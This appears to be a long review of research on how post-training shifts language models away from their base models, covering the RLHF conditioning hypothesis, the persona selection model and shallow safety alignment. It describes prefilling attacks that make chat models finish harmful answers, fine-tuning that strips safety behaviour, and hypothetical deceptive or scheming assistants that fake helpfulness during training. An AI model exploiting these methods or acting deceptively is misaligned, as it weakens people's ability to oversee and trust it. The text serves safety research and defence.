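OpenAI observed that during capabilities-focused RL, o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen, whether in alignment tests, capability tests or games. OpenAI doesn't consider such reasoning harmful in itself, but it is a form of situational awareness, which pretraining barely rewards, so its increase weakens one of the safeguards of staying close to the base model.

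### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

This argument does not rule out fine-tuning. In the section *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly safe because it is much like extra pretraining. They make an exception for text that the model wrote or that was selected for high reward, because no natural data-collection process would have gathered it. Their idea of closeness to the base model therefore differs from the usual one. Training on a model's own text should generally change the model less than training on another writer's, but they worry about it because it may teach the model to predict AI systems, including itself.

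Hubinger and colleagues are less sure about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which they call plausible but uncertain, is that RLHF produces a predictive model implementing "a particular conditional of a pre-trained distribution" rather than, for example, an agent. If the hypothesis is true, an assistant trained to be helpful is predicting text on the condition that the text is helpful, and developers can make it safer by choosing a better condition. If it is false, the assistant may be pursuing reward or something else, and changing the condition might not stop it.

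They describe two ways that RLHF could fail to act as a condition on the pretrained model. First, pretraining requires a model to predict text by many kinds of people, but RLHF requires only one helpful character. Training might therefore discard most of the simulation and keep the character's planning, which would then control the model's behaviour directly. Second, a developer supplies a prompt from outside the model, whereas RLHF has to store the condition in the weights. A description of the right sort of assistant could take more space there than a simple agent that works out what earns reward.

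The main support for the hypothesis is that RLHF starts from a model that is probably a predictor. This support is stronger if training tends to adapt the existing model than if it tends to find the simplest solution regardless of the starting point. Developers can also mix pretraining text into RLHF, or penalise KL divergence from the base model, so that the model must stay capable of general prediction. Hubinger and colleagues consider a small KL divergence useful because it may preserve the mechanism that produces the text.

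### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give this idea a mathematical form. Take one prompt x and let π be any distribution over responses y. With the base model as the reference, RL with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$$

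The reward r can be written as β log exp(r/β), which lets the two sums combine:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, but it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

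Substituting this back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

This solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how strongly the evidence supports that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

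Suppose the base model gives a rude response with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for the rude response and 1 for the polite one.

| Model | Rude | Polite | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.07 nats |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 nats |

At β = 1, the polite response's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e, or 0.272. The rude response's weight stays at 0.9, so the polite response's probability is 0.272 / 1.172, or 23%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the rude response almost disappears. Dividing β by ten has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times. Both results are exact Bayesian updates of the base model, so a fine-tuned model can fit the theory perfectly and still be very far from the base model.

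Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among tied responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, two responses that earn the same reward keep the relative odds the base model gave them, at least in theory. A developer who only wants to rule something out, such as swearing, can aim for a distribution that gives it zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else.

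The proof identifies the best possible distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent it, or training may stop short of it. The penalty may also be too weak for the comparison with Bayesian updating to mean much. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues suspected that normal RL amounts to updating as if the model had seen each example 50 times, although nobody had measured this. Developers also often use an instruction-tuned model as the reference, in which case the prior in the equation is not the base model.

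Stopping early may be a workable substitute for a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training with an explicit KL penalty produced no more true reward than stopping early at the same KL divergence. They take this as a sign that the exact method of limiting drift may not matter much, though they don't think the Bayesian proof covers early stopping.

The equation also describes only what a model outputs. A model that predicts a helpful assistant and one that pretends to be helpful to get through training could both match π* on every training prompt but behave differently elsewhere. Even if RLHF always produces a predictor, the developer may not know what it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" just as well as "this is a very helpful AI". They suggest bounding rewards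 to limit the damage. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, training to the optimum can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the bound helps only if the penalty is also strong.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apply similar ideas to current assistants. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. They are wary of attributing goals to the network itself but are happy to attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader might discuss what Hamlet wants.

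Their evidence includes some odd effects of narrow fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. Models trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have written the examples. The broader misalignment did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following such a request is little evidence of what a person is like.

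They also cite work showing that post-trained models mostly reuse internal representations from pretraining. In one of these studies, fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) fits this pattern, since simple classifiers could detect emotion in the internal activations of base models as well as in those of instruction-tuned models. But the two kinds of model may still use a shared representation differently.

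In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so supporters could also have claimed success if the models had stayed friendly. Someone replied that the training examples were unusually blatant and that the theory requires only more malicious behaviour than in the original model. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

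Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested something closer to a new prediction. If the Assistant's character comes from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise changes in it. Amram gave the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B a hidden prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to act helpful and harmless. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that seemed suspicious. Amram used the base version of Olmo 3 to calculate how likely each remaining answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description.

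Over 30 answers, the comparison separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, and the model that wrote them scored 0.36. So the base model can detect information about the Assistant that the assistant doesn't report. That would be a practical reason to keep the two models similar, because the base model could help audit the finished one. However, when the models wrote number sequences instead of advice, the comparison couldn't distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship. In the main tests, the hidden intention also came from a prompt, and a goal that developed during long RL might be harder to detect.

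### Is fine-tuning only conditioning?

Marks and colleagues call a stricter version of their idea the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. It resembles the RLHF conditioning hypothesis but covers all fine-tuning. On this view, a base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about who wrote the text in front of it. Each training example gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others. The fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor, but it predicts text using the reweighted hypotheses.

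The forum essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares fine-tuning to a market in which traders who predicted the Assistant's words take money from those who didn't. Another commenter on *the persona selection model* agreed that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian updating, but noted that developers usually choose settings that give each new document more weight than a pretraining document. Mixing in pretraining data reduces this imbalance. A lower learning rate should too, which is a reason to prefer light training if the aim is to approximate a Bayesian update.

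Marks and colleagues think the strict view goes too far, partly because of a coin-flip experiment. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, the model must work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model continues the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

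They repeated the test with 50 prompts, pairing each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin went with which task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome it would prefer. Its base model typically stayed near 50%, as a good predictor of coin flips should. Post-training taught the model to write the Assistant's side of a conversation, but it also changed the model's predictions about the user and the coin.

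Post-trained models still behave like base models in some ways when they aren't in a chat. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a data file and continued with the file's metadata. This counts against the claim in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that a post-trained model can no longer produce other kinds of text. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a chat, it always changed the subject.

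These results could mean that the network acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, that it learned to predict stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits leaked into everything the model writes without any new goals forming. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the question. The experiment is good evidence that the model is no longer a neutral predictor, but poor evidence of a hidden agent, because a biased guess about a coin is not an attempt to influence anything. The experiment also shows that a developer who measured drift only on the Assistant's responses could miss a large change elsewhere.

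The experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning causes the bias, because it compared only a base model and a fully trained assistant. Testing intermediate checkpoints would help, since the case for light training depends on the bias appearing late in training or growing slowly.

### What heavier training might do

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether much larger post-training would make the persona selection model less accurate. They think it may weaken one reason for believing the account, because more training gives a language model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, and generally makes it less like its base model. They are less sure about the effect of training on tasks far outside human experience, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once, though this could plausibly make assistants less like personas too. They had not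 noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They find it plausible that it will stay as useful as it has been, but also that it will become much less useful.

In the discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that heavy RL would blur the distinction between the Assistant and the network that simulates it. The commenter pointed to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a model first learns to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training on long tasks then distorts that identity. The model comes to accept some lies, and to value resources and influence for their own sake because they so often helped it succeed. On this account, the Assistant gradually stops resembling anyone in the pretraining data, though no other persona replaces it.

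*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is more optimistic. It argues that the human-like tendencies models pick up in pretraining are mostly benign, and that RL would have to reward rather specific kinds of bad behaviour to turn models into schemers, which pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. It lowers the estimated chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold. If that is right, developers have more room to train heavily than the strict safety argument implies, though 15% is still a large risk.

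### Calls for a light touch

The forum post *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* makes the most explicit proposal for light training. It assumes that fine-tuning strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced the rewarded output. For example, training a model on kind responses without context may do little more than make pleasant words more likely. Presenting those responses as a very kind person's lines in a dialogue may instead strengthen the model's existing representation of kindness.

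The post recommends doing this before the model is clever enough to give good answers for reasons of its own. In the discussion below the post, its writer adds that the fine-tuning should be "light touch" and shouldn't run for a million steps to fix every edge case. RL on subjects such as mathematics would come later, with similar prompts, so that it keeps reinforcing a wish to help. The finished model could therefore end up a long way from its base, and the plan relies on early habits surviving the later training.

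One critic replied that the model may have no true kindness to strengthen, only "pseudo-kindness", which matches kindness on ordinary examples but diverges from it when a much more capable system optimises for it. For example, "the user would rate this reply as kind" is a good guide to kindness in most conversations but would be a terrible goal for a superintelligence. Light training couldn't fix this, because the fault would already be in the base model.

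The post's writer partly agreed, and proposed aiming instead for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction and limits. A roughly corrigible system might consider acquiring more resources to be more helpful, then decide against it because that wouldn't be very corrigible, so small errors would be less dangerous. The critic doubted that the target was large enough for training to hit, and nobody in the exchange offered an experiment that could settle the question.

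### What a predictor might predict

A pure predictor can still produce the words of a dangerous agent. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as the most serious problem with their own approach, especially when the agent is another AI. If someone prompts a powerful model for a brilliant research paper from the future, the model may infer that an AI probably wrote it and predict what that AI would write, including any deception. As AI systems get better at reasoning, a request for excellent reasoning becomes stronger evidence of an AI author.

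Their answer is to choose conditions that point to human authors. This is difficult because a prompt can supply only observations, not facts. A human byline makes a human author more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since bylines can be false. Ordinary assistant training makes the problem worse, because one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal.

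That example counts against light fine-tuning, because a lightly tuned model stays close to a pretrained distribution that includes what people have written about evil machines. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data, which would change the base model rather than the amount of fine-tuning.

Supporters of prediction reply that simulating a deceptive character is safer than being one, because the network has no stake in the deception and therefore no reason to disguise its internal workings from researchers. This would help someone inspecting the network, but not someone who had already run its harmful code.

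### Is web text safer than demonstrations?

Sceptics in the forum debates also question what safety property a model would lose through supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text being predicted from internet text to demonstrations written by people in a laboratory. They add that prompting a base model to do useful work also steers it towards capable, goal-directed characters, because those are the people who do such work.

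Supporters answer that the pretrained distribution describes a real world. A model trained to expect politer conversations has to predict a slightly different world, which may unintentionally change its other predictions. The coin flips and the bird names suggest that such side effects occur. But the bird names came from narrow training on an innocuous subject, so keeping the training narrow isn't enough to prevent side effects, and the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

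### The cost in usefulness

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor of humans can't do what no human could do. Within that limit, they expect predictors to compete fairly well with agents, since a model can plan by predicting people who plan. They think predictors waste some capacity on details such as which synonym a writer would choose, though a prompt that fixes the style should reduce this.

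Step-by-step reasoning worries them more. People break problems into steps that suit people, so a model that faithfully imitates them will often choose steps that are hard for it and ignore ones it would find easy. The developer could ask the model to imitate a person who knows how to divide up work for an AI, but then the model is predicting a world with capable AI in it, which brings back the danger of predicting such an AI.

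Critics argue that the loss of performance could also make this approach less safe. If a well-trained model can already do some valuable job, a developer who relies on conditioning alone may have to wait for a much larger model to do it, and that model could be more dangerous. Supporters reply that larger models are coming anyway, so someone should work out how to use them safely. That is a good reason to study predictors, but it gives a developer little reason to choose a larger, barely tuned model over a smaller one that already does the job.

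## The view that light fine-tuning leaves behaviour weakly anchored

Critics of light fine-tuning think it produces a model that behaves well only until something moves it off the format selected in training. The evidence that a little fine-tuning is enough also supports this concern. If fine-tuning mostly selects one format from the many a base model can already produce, the model can still produce the others, along with any behaviour the developer wanted to remove.

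Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for the old behaviour directly by examining the internals of networks trained on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. Usually the model learned a minimal transformation on top, which they call a "wrapper", that made a capability look as if it had changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where the hidden capability was useful, the capability returned within a few updates. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while training it for something that seems unrelated.

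### Where safety training changes a model

The best-known evidence from real assistants comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in the answer, they gave both versions the same preceding text and computed KL(tuned‖base) for the next token. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ordinary requests.

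Llama 2's chat model opened its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues therefore gave the base models openings like these and let them write the rest. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B, harmful | Gemma 7B, harmful |
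|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without any added words. By this measure, then, adding a few words made the base models about as safe as the chat versions. This is plausible because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help, and base models are trained on a large amount of human writing.

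Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making the model less likely to begin them, and the KL measurements suggest that this is what happened. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer 70% of the time and finishes 90% of the harmful answers it begins. If training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the share of completed harmful answers falls from 63% to 0.09%. The model will do very well on tests of ordinary responses, but it will still finish 90% of the harmful answers it starts.

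The chat version of Llama 2 gave no harmful responses when it wrote the whole answer itself, but 42% were harmful when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% when the first forty were. Unusual sampling settings, which sometimes produce a different opening by chance, also made harmful responses more common. Qi and colleagues argue that many, though not all, of the weaknesses researchers had treated separately arise because alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

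"A few tokens deep" slightly overstates how shallow the change is. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the same divergence for Llama 3.1 8B and found that it fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. A divergence of 0.5 per token adds up to 50 over a hundred tokens, so the later part of the response had also changed, though less.

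### Why the change collects at the start

Part of the explanation is that, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write SFT examples don't start to answer a dangerous request and then refuse halfway through. In RL, the model learns from its own responses, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening to learn from. Preference data may add to the effect, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated in the early tokens.

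Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that early-token alignment would arise even when the model trains on every token of a refusal. They assume that both refusals and harmful answers have a property they call autoregressive consistency, meaning that once a response has begun one way, the base model continues it that way with high confidence. Formally, for any small ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the next token of every training response a probability above 1 − ε.

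A model converts scores called logits into next-token probabilities. If the correct token currently has probability p, SFT pushes its logit up with a strength of 1 − p, so a token at 0.05 gets a push of 0.95 and a token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. When a base model is about to comply with a request, it gives the "I cannot" of a refusal a low probability, so nearly all the learning happens there. The word "request" is already likely after "I cannot fulfill your", so training on it changes little.

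The proof turns this into a bound. When one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits have a norm below √(2ε). If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights θ have a norm of at most C, then for every position t after t_c,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

so one update from the base model can hardly move the late tokens. They remain almost as predictable as before, and the same argument applies to the next update with a slightly larger ε:

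$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + C\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\eta\|\nabla L\| + \tfrac{B}{2}\,\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2$$

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss and B limits how quickly the derivatives can change. Repeating the step K times shows that the late tokens end up within a chosen tolerance of the base model. The result covers both SFT and DPO, but it assumes rather than proves that training succeeds on the early tokens.

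The assumption of near-certainty is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at roughly 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of the property, which is reasonable because ordinary language usually offers several ways to say the same thing. But the bound depends on the strict version. Its suppression factor, √(2ε), is about 0.14 when ε is 0.01, but reaches 1, meaning no suppression, when ε is 0.5. The simpler calculation holds up better, since a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets only about half the push of one with a probability near zero.

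The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. If the weights barely move, almost nothing about the model changes much. The theorem therefore fits light fine-tuning fairly well, and critics can use it as a reason to expect that a small amount of training will have little effect on late tokens. It doesn't cover long training, although researchers first measured the pattern in heavily trained chat models.

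Bach and colleagues had proposed a more general explanation the year before, called gradient concentration. (The gradient determines the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight during training.) They propose that early tokens get a stronger signal because fewer steps of computation lie between them and the loss, whereas the signal for later tokens is diluted as it passes through a long context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive adjustments from many terms of the loss. The argument is informal and assumes that these effects are large enough to matter in practice. It may also wrongly predict that pretraining would have the same weakness, since pretraining uses the same loss over even longer texts and plainly teaches models to write the later parts well.

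Their experiment is more informative than their explanation. As Llama 3.1 8B generated text, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. The rate of harmful responses after a bad start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two. The method only exaggerates differences that training had already made, so the chat model must have learned something about recovering from a bad start, but too weakly for it to show. However, the bad starts were only four tokens long, so the test provides less evidence about recovery in the middle of a long answer.

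In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) derives the RL training signal at each token position. Let h_t be the expected harm of the complete response, given its first t tokens. The signal at position t equals the covariance between h_t and the direction in which the weights would move to make the token there more likely. If the first five tokens settle how harmful a response will be, h_t is the same whichever token comes sixth, so the covariance is zero and there is no training signal from the sixth token onward. Young concludes that more data or longer training can't help, and that developers need a different objective.

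This assumes that the measure of harm is fixed and known, and that the opening of a response determines whether the response is harmful. The same weights produce every token, so changing the early tokens can shift later ones as a side effect. Young proves that these side effects are unrelated to harm, and therefore warns that a high KL divergence late in a response is not evidence of deep alignment. Deep alignment should be measured by how often the model recovers.

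### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 to produce the refusal. The refusal came at the start in half the cases and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. Text that switches from a harmful answer to a refusal doesn't read naturally, which is why it rarely appears in ordinary training data. To protect the model's other behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests with the model's own original responses, four for every safety example.

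When the first five tokens of an answer were already harmful, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty such tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and under unusual sampling settings it fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, while its scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests barely changed. KL divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, as intended, though the paper notes that this measure can't show whether a change is for the better.

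The model learned to recover from bad starts roughly as long as those in its training examples. When the training examples had bad starts of at most five tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell to 3.0% after a five-token bad start but was still 41.8% after a forty-token one. When they had bad starts of up to 100 tokens, the rate was only 6.7% even after a 160-token one, so recovery generalised somewhat beyond the training range.

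The remedy was light fine-tuning. About 160 updates on a few hundred well-chosen examples achieved what the much larger original training had not. But the model already had a great deal of safety training, so this doesn't show that a base model would learn as quickly.

### Holding the opening in place

The other remedy protects an assistant during later training. Qi and colleagues found that when someone fine-tunes a chat model on new data, even harmless data, the early tokens get by far the largest adjustments. Chat models have learned to begin with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while a dataset of database queries goes straight to the query, so the model initially gives the first token a low probability. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates also disturb the refusal openings.

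Their loss limits how far each token can move from the chat model that the training started with:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, π_aligned is the original chat model and β_t sets the strength of the limit at position t. At the start of training this behaves exactly like SFT. As a token becomes more likely than it originally was, its further adjustments shrink. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, its adjustments have 89% of their normal weight if β_t is 0.1, but only 2% if β_t is 2. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

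The table gives the share of harmful responses after further fine-tuning. Before it, the share was 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

| Data for the further training | Llama 2, ordinary SFT | Llama 2, limited | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
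| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned the new tasks, though sometimes less well. Llama 2 reached 37.4% accuracy on school mathematics with the limit and 41.7% without it. Applying the strong limit to every token kept the model safe but ruined the training, with mathematics accuracy at 2.1%. Applying the weak limit to every token preserved the learning, but 86.2% of responses were harmful after training on harmful examples. Protecting the first five tokens in particular therefore seems to matter, which is good evidence that much of the safety behaviour depends on those tokens.

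However, the new loss wasn't responsible for all of the improvement the table shows on the harmless datasets. The limited runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, and the ordinary runs didn't. When Qi and colleagues added the same warmup to ordinary SFT, harmful responses after training on dialogue summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8% without any special loss. When the training examples were harmful, warmup alone didn't help, and the new loss was necessary.

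This remedy is available only to someone who controls the later training, such as a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through a service. It also supports staying close to a finished assistant rather than to a base model. It does not settle whether trained behaviour survives without this protection.

### Is light fine-tuning to blame?

Heavy fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent early-token alignment. Qi and colleagues found it in Llama 2 and Gemma, which they chose because their developers had aligned them more rigorously than most open models, with methods closest to those behind leading commercial systems. They didn't compare these with lightly tuned models, so their results can't show that light training causes the problem. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that light fine-tuning produces fragile assistants and heavier fine-tuning would produce sturdy ones.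 A direct test would fine-tune one base model on growing amounts of the same safety data and check at each stage how well it recovers from a bad start.

Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing whether more of the same training would fix the problem. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on plain refusals, and trained a separate copy on refusals that followed a bad start, using the same 256 requests. After bad starts of 25 to 100 tokens, the model with extra plain refusals failed to recover in 75% to 84% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% for the model with recovery examples. The gap is very large, although the comparison is a little unfair to plain refusals because Llama 2's chat model had written them itself and had almost nothing left to learn from them. The scoring also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, even if it was harmless.

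How training is organised can matter even when the data stay the same. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to retrain three chat models whose safety training had been removed. One version of each model was trained on the preference pairs in random order. The other was trained on them from easy to hard in three stages, and after each stage the current model became the new reference for the penalty on drift. The number of updates was equal for two of the models and slightly lower for the third. On three safety benchmarks, harmful responses averaged 23.5% with the random order and 9.9% with the staged order.

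Both versions also lowered the log-probability of harmful text at tokens 20 to 100, well past the opening, by an average of 3.3 with the random order and 9.0 with the stages. Even the smaller reduction makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO must leave the probabilities of late tokens unchanged. However, even with equal updates, resetting the reference lets a model drift further for the same penalty, so the staged version may have improved partly because it drifted more.

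The text a model learns to write also affects where the change appears. *ShallowDefend* describes a model that assesses a request before deciding.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence between the model versions with and without safety training spreads across that assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but is very low on general prompts.

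That last result bears on whether a developer can combine deep alignment with low drift. Young thinks there is a trade-off. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the base model would turn back with probability 0.01. Raising that to 0.6 adds about 2.1 nats of drift at that one position, and a model that can turn back anywhere adds drift at every position. On this account, a tight limit on drift favours early-token alignment, because it produces refusals with the least drift. If a base model already opens with a refusal 5% of the time, making it always do so and changing nothing else adds only 3 nats for the whole response.

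But the usual measure of drift averages over the responses that the tuned model writes. If the model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, changing its behaviour after such a start by 10 nats adds only 0.01 nats to the average. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot in rare situations and still keep it close to the base model everywhere else. The small losses that Qi and colleagues measured after recovery training are more consistent with this than with a steep trade-off.

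Most of this evidence also concerns refusals, which are unusual because the first few words nearly determine the rest of the reply. The opening words don't determine whether a sum is right or a long explanation is honest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the findings fit early-token alignment in selected models and settings, but don't establish that post-training affects only style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that coin flips would land in its own favour, which is one sign that post-training changed its behaviour well beyond the start of a reply.

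## The view that the training data matters more than the amount

Advocates of light fine-tuning and their critics mostly argue about how much training a model should get. Other researchers think drift depends mainly on where the training responses come from, so the amount is the wrong thing to limit. On this view, a model trained for a long time on its own outputs can stay closer to its starting point than a model trained briefly on responses from another source.

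### Less forgetting for the same skill

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or requests that call for a particular software tool. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with RL, using the same prompts. For SFT, they collected responses from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept only those with the right final answer. For RL, they gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. They left out the KL penalty, so the objective did not reward staying close to the starting model.

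A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison has to hold new-task performance equal. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy. They measured retention on six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. With RL, these scores hardly moved as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in the scores. The 7B and 14B versions of the model showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry task.

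The RL runs involved at least as much training as the SFT runs. They generated 64 responses to every prompt, while the SFT models for mathematics and chemistry were trained on one response per prompt, once or twice.

SFT also changed how the models processed text unrelated to the task. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured how much training had changed the relationships among each model's internal representations of them. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with RL scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

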